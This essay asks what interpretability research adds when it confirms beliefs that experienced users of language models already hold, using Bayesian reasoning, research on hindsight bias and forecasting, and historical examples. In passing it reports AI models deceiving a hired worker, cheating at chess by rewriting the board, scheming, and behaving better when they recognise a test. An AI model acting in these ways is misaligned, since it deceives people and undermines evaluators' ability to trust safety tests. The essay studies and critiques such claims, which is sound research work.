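# What Interpretability Adds When It Confirms What Experienced Users of Language Models Already Believe

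## The dispute and the terms it needs

People who spend long hours with language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, form beliefs about how the models behave and sometimes about how they work inside. Interpretability researchers study the same models by examining or altering their internal calculations. Occasionally they report something that a group of users already believed. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models*, with evidence that its Claude models have a small set of internal patterns they can report and use in deliberate reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Janus, a pseudonymous observer of language models, praised the "extremely high caliber" of the research and added that the way models behave had already led janus to believe the "qualitative shape" of the finding. Zvi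 Mowshowitz reprinted the remark in his review, *No Space Like J-Space* (2026).

Janus had only skimmed Anthropic's summary at that point, and a "qualitative shape" could fit many different findings. Still, if someone who mostly talks to models had the outline roughly right before the laboratory published, what did the measurement add? And how much weight should the next such hunch get before anyone has tested it?

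### What users read and what researchers measure

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, outputs a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most users see only the transcript, which consists of the user's messages, the model's replies and, where the company shows it, the chain of thought, the working text the model produces before its answer.

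*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes the long calculation that turns input into output in a transformer, the design that most current language models share. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Recording them requires the model's files, so only Anthropic can do it for Claude, but anyone with enough hardware can do it for an openly released model.

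Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which makes two kinds of experiment possible. If *h* is the activations at one position and *v* is a direction of length one, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and the researcher looks for a change in the output. Ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which removes the part of *h* along *v*. A swap removes one direction and adds another. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and replaced the pattern for "soccer" with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude named rugby. The swap shows that the answer depends on the pattern, whereas reading the "soccer" pattern without changing it would have shown only that the pattern and the answer occur together.

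### From a chat to an instrument

Informal observation means judging a model by using it and reading its output, with no fixed procedure, count or comparison. A short version, in which people try a few prompts of their own and go by impression, is commonly called a "vibe check". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call the practice vibe-testing and define it by the tester's choice of what to ask and what standard to judge the answer by. Most of the 51 people they surveyed, nearly all of them technical users, had done it. An experienced user is someone with long, varied practice of this sort, whether or not they also research models.

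Formal instrumentation is a measuring procedure that others can repeat, with fixed inputs, a stated scoring method and a known error rate. It differs from informal observation by degree. A procedure is more formal if the inputs stay the same, somebody counts the outcomes, there is a baseline to compare them with, the judge does not know the source of each answer (blinding), and a stranger could repeat the procedure and get about the same result. Five common practices compare roughly as follows.

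| Practice | Fixed inputs | Counting | Comparison | Blinding | Others can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single chat | No | No | No | No | Barely |
| Personal test prompts, kept for years | Yes | Rarely | With earlier models | No | The prompts, yes; the verdict, no |
| Blind side-by-side comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually an answer key does the scoring | Yes |
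| Activation measurement | Yes, if done with care | Yes, if done with care | With the unaltered model | Varies | Yes, given the model's files |

A single chat is weak evidence partly because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. One conversation shows that an output can occur, but not whether it occurs once in three attempts or once in three thousand.

Keeping the prompt fixed helps. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about using AI, asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane, and the programmer Simon Willison asks every model for a pelican on a bicycle. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick says such tests give him a feel for a model, but that varying answers make any contest between models unfair unless the tester is rigorous. As a step toward rigor, he asked each of several models ten times to rate, from 1 to 10, the prospects of a dubious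 business that would deliver guacamole by drone. The ratings differed widely between models but were fairly consistent within each one. With only one answer per model, he could not have known whether a high rating was typical of that model or due to chance.

Mollick points to GDPval, a study by OpenAI, as an example of blind comparison. Experts with an average of 14 years in their industries wrote realistic projects that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other paid experts then did the work, and a third group of experts graded it without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it, spending more than an hour on each question. The grades are still human judgements, and the blinding only stops graders from being lenient towards a favourite.

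Benchmarks remove all or nearly all of the grader's judgment by fixing the questions and the scoring rule. They are easy to repeat but may not measure anything a user cares about. Mollick notes that public answer keys end up in training data and that some tests contain many errors. He also points to a question in the popular MMLU-Pro about the cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*, and has no idea what a correct answer to it shows.

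The place of an activation measurement in the table depends on how people use it, even though it sounds like the most scientific practice there. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs, the Jacobian lens, by working out how a tiny change in the activations at each layer would shift the scores of every token, now and later in the text, and then averaging over a thousand prompts. The lens is a fixed procedure that turns any activation into a ranked list of words. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic had asked him to write, that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly released model. His replication therefore comes from a different laboratory and uses a different model. He also expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss things. It is still a vibe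 check if someone runs the lens on one prompt, sees the word "fake" near the top of the list and concludes that the model has spotted a test.

### Four positions

A confirming result is a measured finding that agrees with what some group already believed. Such a result is not redundant for everyone, because a belief can be secure for janus and look like folklore to a company or a regulator that has to make decisions about the same model. The case for calling it redundant is that when years of reading transcripts have made a belief secure, a measurement that agrees with it changes nobody's plans, and the researchers could have spent those months on something still in doubt. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives this case some support from a related question. It found that AI agents with activation-reading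 tools predicted the results of prompt experiments no better than agents that only read the transcript. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, raises a milder doubt by asking what is different this time after several earlier claims to have read a model's mind.

A more favorable view is that confirming results vindicate the informal observers, and that laboratories should listen to them sooner. Mowshowitz comes close to this view when he writes that the split in how models process information "is not a new phenomenon" and that he distinctly remembers the reports janus refers to. The best reason for this view is that experienced users encounter odd cases that no designer of tests would think to include. janus says the split is easiest to notice in such edge cases, and had discussed one of them with Claude Opus 4.1 almost a year earlier.

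People remember the hunches that turned out to be right. Without a list of everything else the same observers believed that year, no one can calculate how often they were right, and a group that produces enough hunches will see some of them confirmed regardless of its skill.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest statement of the view that informal reports count for little until somebody measures. The paper, written by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals at odds with what people want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the story spread, but researchers had not worked out how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance.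 The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

The comparison is uncomfortable because the people who read too much into the signs knew the animals best. Allen and Beatrix Gardner lived with Washoe and raised her like their own child, and Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's "mother". After so long with the animals, they had more material to pick from and more reason to hope.

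Summerfield and colleagues criticise published research, so they are not siding with laboratories against users. They discuss the well-known story, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, that the model tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker and deceive him into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model, and the transcript is not public. They also consider counts insufficient on their own. They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games in one study of cheating at chess, but they object that the study's definition of a "hack" also included moves that were merely unexpected, which a bad player makes too. They say that specific examples can be extremely informative, and ask researchers to add how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

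That request leaves much room for informal work. A single well-documented transcript can prove that a behaviour is possible if nobody coached the model into it, though it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Mollick and Itzhak et al. both hold that each method needs the other. Itzhak et al. think that vibe-testing picks up useful qualities that benchmarks miss, such as how well an answer fits a person's way of working, but that its findings are scattered and hard to compare. They propose structuring vibe-testing so that others can run it. Mollick thinks the choice of method depends on the stakes. He says impressions can be enough for an individual choosing a tool, but an organisation that will take advice from a model thousands of times should test it systematically on its own tasks, since neither vibes nor general benchmarks will show how the model handles them.

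The best reason for this fourth position is that the two methods have different weaknesses. Users notice things nobody thought to measure, but they are bad at judging how often those things happen. Measurement gives a rate, but only for what someone decided to count. An exchange in Mowshowitz's review is a good example of a user turning a hunch into something a laboratory can test. Thebes, another pseudonymous observer, proposed a follow-up to Anthropic's work in which researchers would insert words into a model's output that conflict with its usual preferences, then check whether it does worse at tasks that depend on the limited set of patterns Anthropic had found. Thebes guessed from experience that the answer was "absolutely yes", and wrote this down without knowing the result. Interpretability tools can also suggest ideas to researchers, and Nanda expects to use the Jacobian lens mainly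 to find hypotheses he might not have thought of.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the belief is true, whether the observer had good grounds for it, and whether anyone learned anything from the measurement. These questions can have different answers in the same case.

Whether Anthropic's result confirms that a user's belief is true depends on how much the user believed. The philosopher Robert Long and his co-commentators, whom Mowshowitz quotes, separate three claims of increasing strength: that some of a model's internal representations are accessible to it, that those representations form a unified stream, and that the stream is a global workspace, a hub that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. They find the evidence strong for privileged, accessible representations but want more before accepting a workspace.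 Nanda is persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results and gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. The paper therefore supports the belief that models have "two kinds of processing", but it may not yet confirm anything more specific. A belief vague enough to fit any of these outcomes would gain very little support from any of them.

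Whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether the observer had good grounds for it, because people can be right by luck. The test of grounds is whether the observer would have come to the same belief if it had been false. Suppose someone believes that a model has a split between deliberate and automatic processing because the model's output described one. The training text is full of human writing about conscious and unconscious thought, so the model might well produce that description whether or not the split exists. A pattern of errors that is hard to explain in any other way would be better grounds. People who make the vindication argument tend to go straight from "they were right" to "they had good reason". Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and treat a belief as false because nobody had quantitative evidence for it.

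Whether the measurement taught readers anything depends on the reader. Nanda writes that he already suspected such a space existed and so needed little evidence, but that the paper should be compelling even to sceptical observers. Mowshowitz, who remembered the earlier reports, says that the paper changed his understanding of language models quite a bit. Even janus had something to learn from it beyond the outline, because nobody could have worked out from a transcript Anthropic's estimates that the special patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

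## What a result that confirms a belief can add

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a number for how far the same result should move different readers. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1, because they think it nine times as likely to be true as false. When a result comes in, the rule is:

*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

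The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the result is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

### The same result for a believer and a sceptic

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a model internally recognises artificial test scenarios, even when its replies give no sign of it. A sceptic puts the chance at 20%. A researcher devises a test, using the model's activations, that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so it multiplies each person's odds by 8. The user's odds rise from 9:1 to 72:1, or about 98.6%. The sceptic's rise from 1:4 to 2:1, or about 67%.

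The user's confidence rose by less than nine percentage points and the sceptic's by 47, so the experiment could change very little for the user and still be the most informative paper of the year for the sceptic. Their views are also much closer than before, which matters if they have to agree on what to do about the model.

The test could also have lowered the user's confidence, though. A negative result has a probability of 20% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 2/9, and it would have lowered the user's odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. By the user's own estimates, the chance of a negative result was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27%. A user who would have explained a negative result away can't count the positive one as support, because neither result would have lowered their confidence.

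Now suppose the researcher uses a lax test, which comes out positive 70% of the time even if the claim is false, perhaps because the measurement reacts to any oddly worded prompt. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, and almost nobody's confidence in the claim changes much.

| | Before | Strict test, positive | Strict test, negative | Lax test, positive | Lax test, negative |
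|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 98.6% | 67% | 91% | 86% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 67% | 5% | 22% | 14% |

Sixteen independent positive results from the lax test would move either of them only as far as one from the strict test. Yet after either test, a headline that researchers had confirmed what users suspected would be true. The tests differ in how often they give a positive result when the claim is false, and researchers can learn that rate only by running the measurement on cases where they already know the claim is false. The rate may be high for a new interpretability tool. Neel Nanda expects Anthropic's Jacobian lens to produce many false positives, which is a reason to treat a single reading from it as closer to a result from the lax test.

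The calculation also assumes that the result is independent of the evidence that made the user 90% sure. If the researcher builds the test from the same transcripts that convinced the user, the user will count that evidence twice by updating on the result.

### Size, limits and causes

So far the claim has been either true or false, but most beliefs about models are vaguer. "The model recognises tests" could mean that it recognises 2% of them or 95%, and a company would respond very differently to those two figures. A measurement can supply the rate even when nobody doubted that the model recognises some tests.

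A result that confirms a belief can also correct it where it was wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers and recorded how many tried to return them. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with about $13 and 66% of those with about $94. The real figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the wallets with the most money, so a study of those wallets alone would have seemed to confirm their intuition. But they missed the main finding, that people were more likely to return a wallet the more money it held.

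An experienced user's belief about a language model may likewise be accurate for the kinds of conversation they have most often and wrong elsewhere, and they would have no way to notice. A researcher who varies the conditions can find where the belief stops holding.

Causes are even harder to infer from transcripts. If a model behaves well in artificial scenarios, a user might guess that it does so because it has recognised a test. A researcher with access to the activations can check this by removing the pattern associated with recognising tests and seeing whether the good behaviour goes away. If it does, the company has learned that its safety tests overstate how well the model will behave in ordinary use. A user who was right that the model recognises tests might not have known whether this affected its behaviour.

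A published measurement can also be checked by people who were not involved. Users who discussed a model's split between deliberate and automatic processing have their memories and perhaps some old posts. Nanda could rerun Anthropic's procedure on another model because the procedure was public. For a regulator who was not part of the users' conversations, being able to check the result may matter more than any change in the users' own confidence.

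### Feeling that one knew it all along

The user in the example stated a probability before the test. Readers of real research usually estimate what they would have expected only after seeing the answer, and they are not good at it.

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed two volumes of research on American soldiers in the Second World War, part of a work that drew on about 600,000 interviews and 300 studies. Lazarsfeld (1949), in *The American Soldier*, lists some supposed findings with a short explanation of each, asks why anyone should spend money establishing such obvious things, and then says that every statement is the opposite of what the researchers found. One false statement was that educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms, as one would expect of intellectuals. Another was that men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities because they were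 used to hardship. A third was that southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands, when in fact the researchers found that they coped no better. *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* reprints the passage, and Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes his further point that readers would have called the true findings obvious too.

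Lazarsfeld was making a rhetorical point. He picked the statements himself and did not count how many readers he fooled. In a later online discussion, *Hindsight Devalues Science*, one reader reported judging six of the statements before looking up the answers, and getting four right. The reader suggested tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse each statement, which would make the trick a fair test.

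The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran something close to that test and reported it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four were told a false one.

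Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkas won likewise gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the outcome. Across six versions of the experiment, students rated the announced outcome as more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also expressed the shift as a likelihood ratio, which averaged 1.96, meaning that hearing something had happened roughly doubled the odds that students thought the passage alone had justified.

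The announced ending also changed which details the students considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it much lower. Someone who rereads old chats after a paper comes out could easily do the same, noticing the odd exchanges that fit the paper and dismissing the others as noise.

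In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. The average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. So the students could not set aside what they knew when asked to, and they credited other people with foresight they did not have. Experienced users and their admirers may therefore overrate what those users knew before a paper appeared.

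If a sceptic's memory shifted by the same factor, and they would have said 20% before the strict test, they might remember their earlier estimate as 33%. They would then think the paper had moved them from 33% to 67%, and would give it less credit than it deserved.

It is unclear how far to trust the exact figures. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's study and two failures. The success was by Chen and colleagues, who repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021. One of the failures was a preregistered 2025 study by Seda and colleagues. These mixed results are reason enough not to correct people's memories by a fixed amount, but they do not make "I already knew that" a reliable report.

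### Writing the forecast down first

The remedy is to ask people what they expect before the result exists. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed making this a routine part of research and launched the Social Science Prediction Platform for it. Researchers post a 5-to-15-minute survey describing a planned study, and forecasters predict the study's results without seeing each other's answers. Readers can later compare the results with what people expected beforehand. A registered prediction is a forecast written down and dated before the result is known.

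Comparing results with forecasts changes which results count as surprising. Researchers normally test whether an effect differs from zero, so a study that finds no effect looks like a failure and journals are reluctant to publish it. If most forecasters expected a large effect, the same null result would be surprising. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers containing forecasts of research results and found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero, so even experts who would have called an effect obvious had often misjudged its size.

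DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated the effects on average. Academics did slightly better than other people. Expertise in the field did not help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

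The findings on expertise had a precedent. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a task. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and experience with the subject did not make an expert more accurate. As a group, the experts beat students and members of the public at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the incentives from best to worst. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules and often did worse. The scientists also overestimated how often published psychology findings would replicate.

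All this evidence concerns human behaviour, and long practice may help more with language models, where a user can try a prompt and see the answer within seconds. The evidence is still a reason to give the average view of many experienced users more weight than the opinion of one famous user, and to be wary of treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

AI researchers have tried something similar on a small scale. Owain Evans and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Evans told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his team had asked people to predict the result in "a little survey", without revealing that it was surprising, and that people did not expect it. The survey was informal, but it is some evidence that emergent misalignment was not obvious beforehand,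 even to people who find it obvious now.

### Counting the hunches that failed

Registered predictions also help with selective memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked students, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked the students to recall their forecasts. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had called very unlikely took place, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely did.

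The students were remembering answers to a fixed list of questions, but people who discuss language models online rarely keep a list of their hunches. Suppose a community produces 200 specific hunches in a year, and each has a one in ten chance of matching a later result by luck. About twenty will match, and someone who hears only about those twenty will think the community has remarkable insight, even though all the matches were luck.

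On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. Sparse autoencoders are tools that split a model's activations into many simpler features. When the paper came out later that month, he wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it had "underperformed my expectations". According to the question page for a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, the first three clearly happened and the others did not. The market was on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year, and it resolved to no.

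If Casper had mentioned only his three successes, he would have seemed to know in advance what Anthropic would do. Three out of ten is also too crude a summary, because the predictions were not equally difficult. He gave a 99% probability to the first, that people would look at the inputs that activated a feature and judge whether they made sense, so getting it right showed very little. Because he attached a probability to each prediction, a reader can check whether the ones he thought likely happened more often than the ones he doubted. The predictions were about the contents of a paper, so they are weak evidence of how well Casper understands models, but a user could record beliefs about a model's behaviour in the same form.

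### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. Agreement with the data is weak evidence by itself, because many false claims agree with the same data. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable a worse fit would have been if the claim were false.

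If the claim in the earlier example were false, the strict test would have come out negative 90% of the time and the lax test only 30%, so passing the strict test is stronger evidence for the claim. Mayo's approach, unlike the Bayesian one, does not require anyone to put a probability on the claim. This is useful here because the user and the sceptic may never agree on whether to start at 90% or 20%, but they can agree before the experiment on how often the test would catch a false claim.

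Severity also depends on how the researcher or user found the result. Suppose someone runs the strict test on ten prompts and reports the one that came out positive. If the claim is false and each prompt has a 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the prompts are independent. If the claim is true, at least one positive is almost certain. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 8 to about 1.5, and the sceptic should move from 20% to only about 28%. Someone who shares one striking chat out of many is making the same kind of selection, whether or not they mean to.

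A vague claim can weaken a test in the same way. A user who believes that a model's processing is split could make the claim easier to refute by predicting which tasks the model will do worse on, and which it won't, when a researcher removes a given pattern. A positive result would then give everyone, including the user, much stronger evidence.

Hindsight makes a test less severe after the result is known. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them put their ideas through "inordinately weak tests" and will find little reason to change them. A user who remembers every paper's findings as more or less what they expected will keep thinking their picture of the model is fine.

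### When a test costs more than it teaches

Not every belief is worth testing. If the user in the example had been 99% sure, a positive result on the strict test would have raised that to about 99.9% and a negative one would have lowered it to about 96%. If the user would act the same at 96% as at 99.9%, the test cannot affect what they do, and the researcher's month would have been better spent on something else. Lazarsfeld's imagined reader makes this complaint about "obvious" findings. *The American Soldier* also had real critics. Partisan Review (1949) granted that social science dealt with important problems but attacked its "pretensions to new knowledge and to new certitude".

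The complaint is fair when everyone who influences the decision is already sure, but in the worked example not everyone is. Suppose a company will redesign its safety tests if it thinks the claim is more likely than not. The strict test cannot change the user's advice, because even a negative result leaves the user 67% confident in the claim. But if the sceptic controls the budget, a positive result raises the sceptic's confidence from 20% to 67%, and the company redesigns its tests. Whether the experiment is worth running therefore depends on who will make the decision and what they believe now.

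Forecasts can help researchers decide which experiments to run. Eva Vivalt told Behavioral Scientist that researchers might want to concentrate on studies with the most uncertainty, or with the best chance of changing a policy decision. DellaVigna and colleagues imagine a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force and enough participants to test three. If the team has kept a record of its members' past forecasts, it can give more weight to the members whose forecasts were accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt add that researchers should shrink the forecasts, since people tend to overestimate effects.

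AI research has the same shortage of experiments relative to ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI agents can now generate far more ideas than anyone can test. It uses 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results to train small models to pick the better one, and reports that they can outperform much larger models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time did no better than guessing at a similar task without special training. A system built for the task was right 63.6% of the time when tested on whether its skill carried over to new material, where guessing would get 50%. A tool with that error rate can help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but it cannot replace the experiments. However, these tasks compared plausible, closely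 matched ideas, and a claim that every experienced user accepts should be easier to predict.

Forecasting also takes resources, as Evans and colleagues point out, and its accuracy is weak to moderate for some tasks. But a short survey takes far fewer resources than an interpretability experiment, and it can show whether other people agree with a claim that its believers call settled. If the answers range from 20% to 90%, people disagree too much to justify skipping the experiment.

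If everyone answers 95%, skipping the experiment is usually sensible. But Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told Behavioral Scientist that agreement on something "doesn't mean that it's correct", and the platform's results suggest that confident people deserve no special trust. A laboratory could test a small random sample of the claims that its experts and users put at 95%. If those estimates are accurate, about one in twenty of the claims should be false. If a quarter are false, the laboratory has been skipping experiments that it needed to run.

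## What other fields found about expert judgement and instruments

Social scientists who forecast experiments get little practice at it. Someone who talks to language models every day is more like a clinician who sees patients every day, and psychologists have compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas for more than seventy years.

### Clinicians and formulas

Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising therapist, collected about twenty early studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each study, professionals predicted an outcome for a person, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, and a formula predicted the same outcome by combining a few facts in a fixed way. In one study, counsellors interviewed new university students and read their test results before predicting their grades.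 A formula that used only each student's school rank and one aptitude score did at least as well. Across all the studies, the professionals were clearly better in at most one.

By 1989, nearly a hundred studies had compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* and reported that the formula equalled or beat the expert in almost every study. In one study they describe, 29 judges tried to tell from a personality questionnaire whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Even after judges practised on hundreds more cases, with the correct diagnosis available straight after each answer, none of them matched the rule.

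*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This is a reason to worry about judgements of a language model that are based on long conversations with it.

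But the formulas only combined information, which a person often had to collect first. Dawes and his co-authors give the example of a peculiar floating gait in some patients with schizophrenia, which a trained observer can spot and a questionnaire would miss. They argue that being uniquely able to notice something does not make a person uniquely able to work out what it predicts. An experienced user may likewise be the first to notice that a model's tone changes when a prompt looks artificial. But that user may not be able to judge from memory how often the tone changes, or whether the change predicts anything about the model's behaviour. A laboratory could ask users what to look for, have people mark each transcript for it, and use a formula to weigh the results.

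Users might answer that they know when a rule doesn't apply. Meehl agreed that this can happen. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions, and Dawes and his co-authors report that the clinicians' corrections do more harm than good.

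### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have excellent intuition. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident people. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to predict outcomes reliably, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests detect it. People who predict share prices or distant political events do not meet the first. Kahneman and Klein add that experts can be confident whether or not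 the conditions hold, so their confidence is not evidence that the conditions are met.

Language models are fairly regular in that a given version with given settings has stable tendencies, even if single answers vary, and a user can sample it hundreds of times in a week. But companies release new versions every few months and can change the hidden instructions a model receives without telling anyone. Such changes have already made some skills less useful. In a thread Vendrov started in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, one commenter recalls that early models wrote much better code if the prompt resembled text that a brilliant programmer would continue. Later training made models write that way by default, so a clever prompt now helps much less.

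How well the feedback condition holds depends on the belief.

| Belief | Does it carry over to new versions? | Feedback from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| "This prompt will produce code that runs" | Often | Clear, within minutes |
| "The model makes mistakes about my field" | Partly, since training may fix them | Clear, if the user checks |
| "The model behaves better when it suspects a test" | Unknown | Rare and ambiguous |
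| "The model is anxious" | Unknown | Only the model's own words |

Kahneman and Klein's account therefore gives reason to trust a programmer about the first row but not about the last. They describe professionals as skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others, without knowing which. Even a belief close to the first row can be wrong, since experienced developers in one controlled trial misjudged whether AI tools had sped them up.

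An interpretability experiment can supply some of the feedback that conversation cannot. If users record their predictions about what a model represents internally before a laboratory measures it, they can learn how accurate those predictions were. After enough rounds their predictions might improve, provided that the laboratory also reports the ones that failed.

### How thermometers came to overrule the hand

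Measurements can give users feedback only if they are trustworthy, and it is hard to see how to establish that for a new kind of instrument. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To know that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist would have to compare its volume with the true temperature at many points. But the scientist can learn the true temperature only from a thermometer, whose accuracy is in doubt.

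Chang argues that people improved their standards in stages, starting from the feeling of hot and cold. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, were tubes in which air or liquid expanded, with no meaningful numbers on them. People accepted them because the level rose when things felt hotter. Once the two generally agreed, people could trust the instrument over their hands in particular cases. For example, the same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cold to a hand that has been in hot water. Because these sensations conflict, it made sense to trust the thermoscope instead.

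A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points. Experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water, which had seemed an obvious choice, varied with the air pressure, the material of the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in the water. The temperature of steam was steadier. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since two different readings of the same temperature cannot both be right. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed increasingly at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities.

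Given this history, a confirming result can be valuable as evidence that the tool works. A new instrument needs such results first, even if they look redundant. If a new way of reading activations agrees with people where they are reliable, there is some reason to use it where nobody has an impression.

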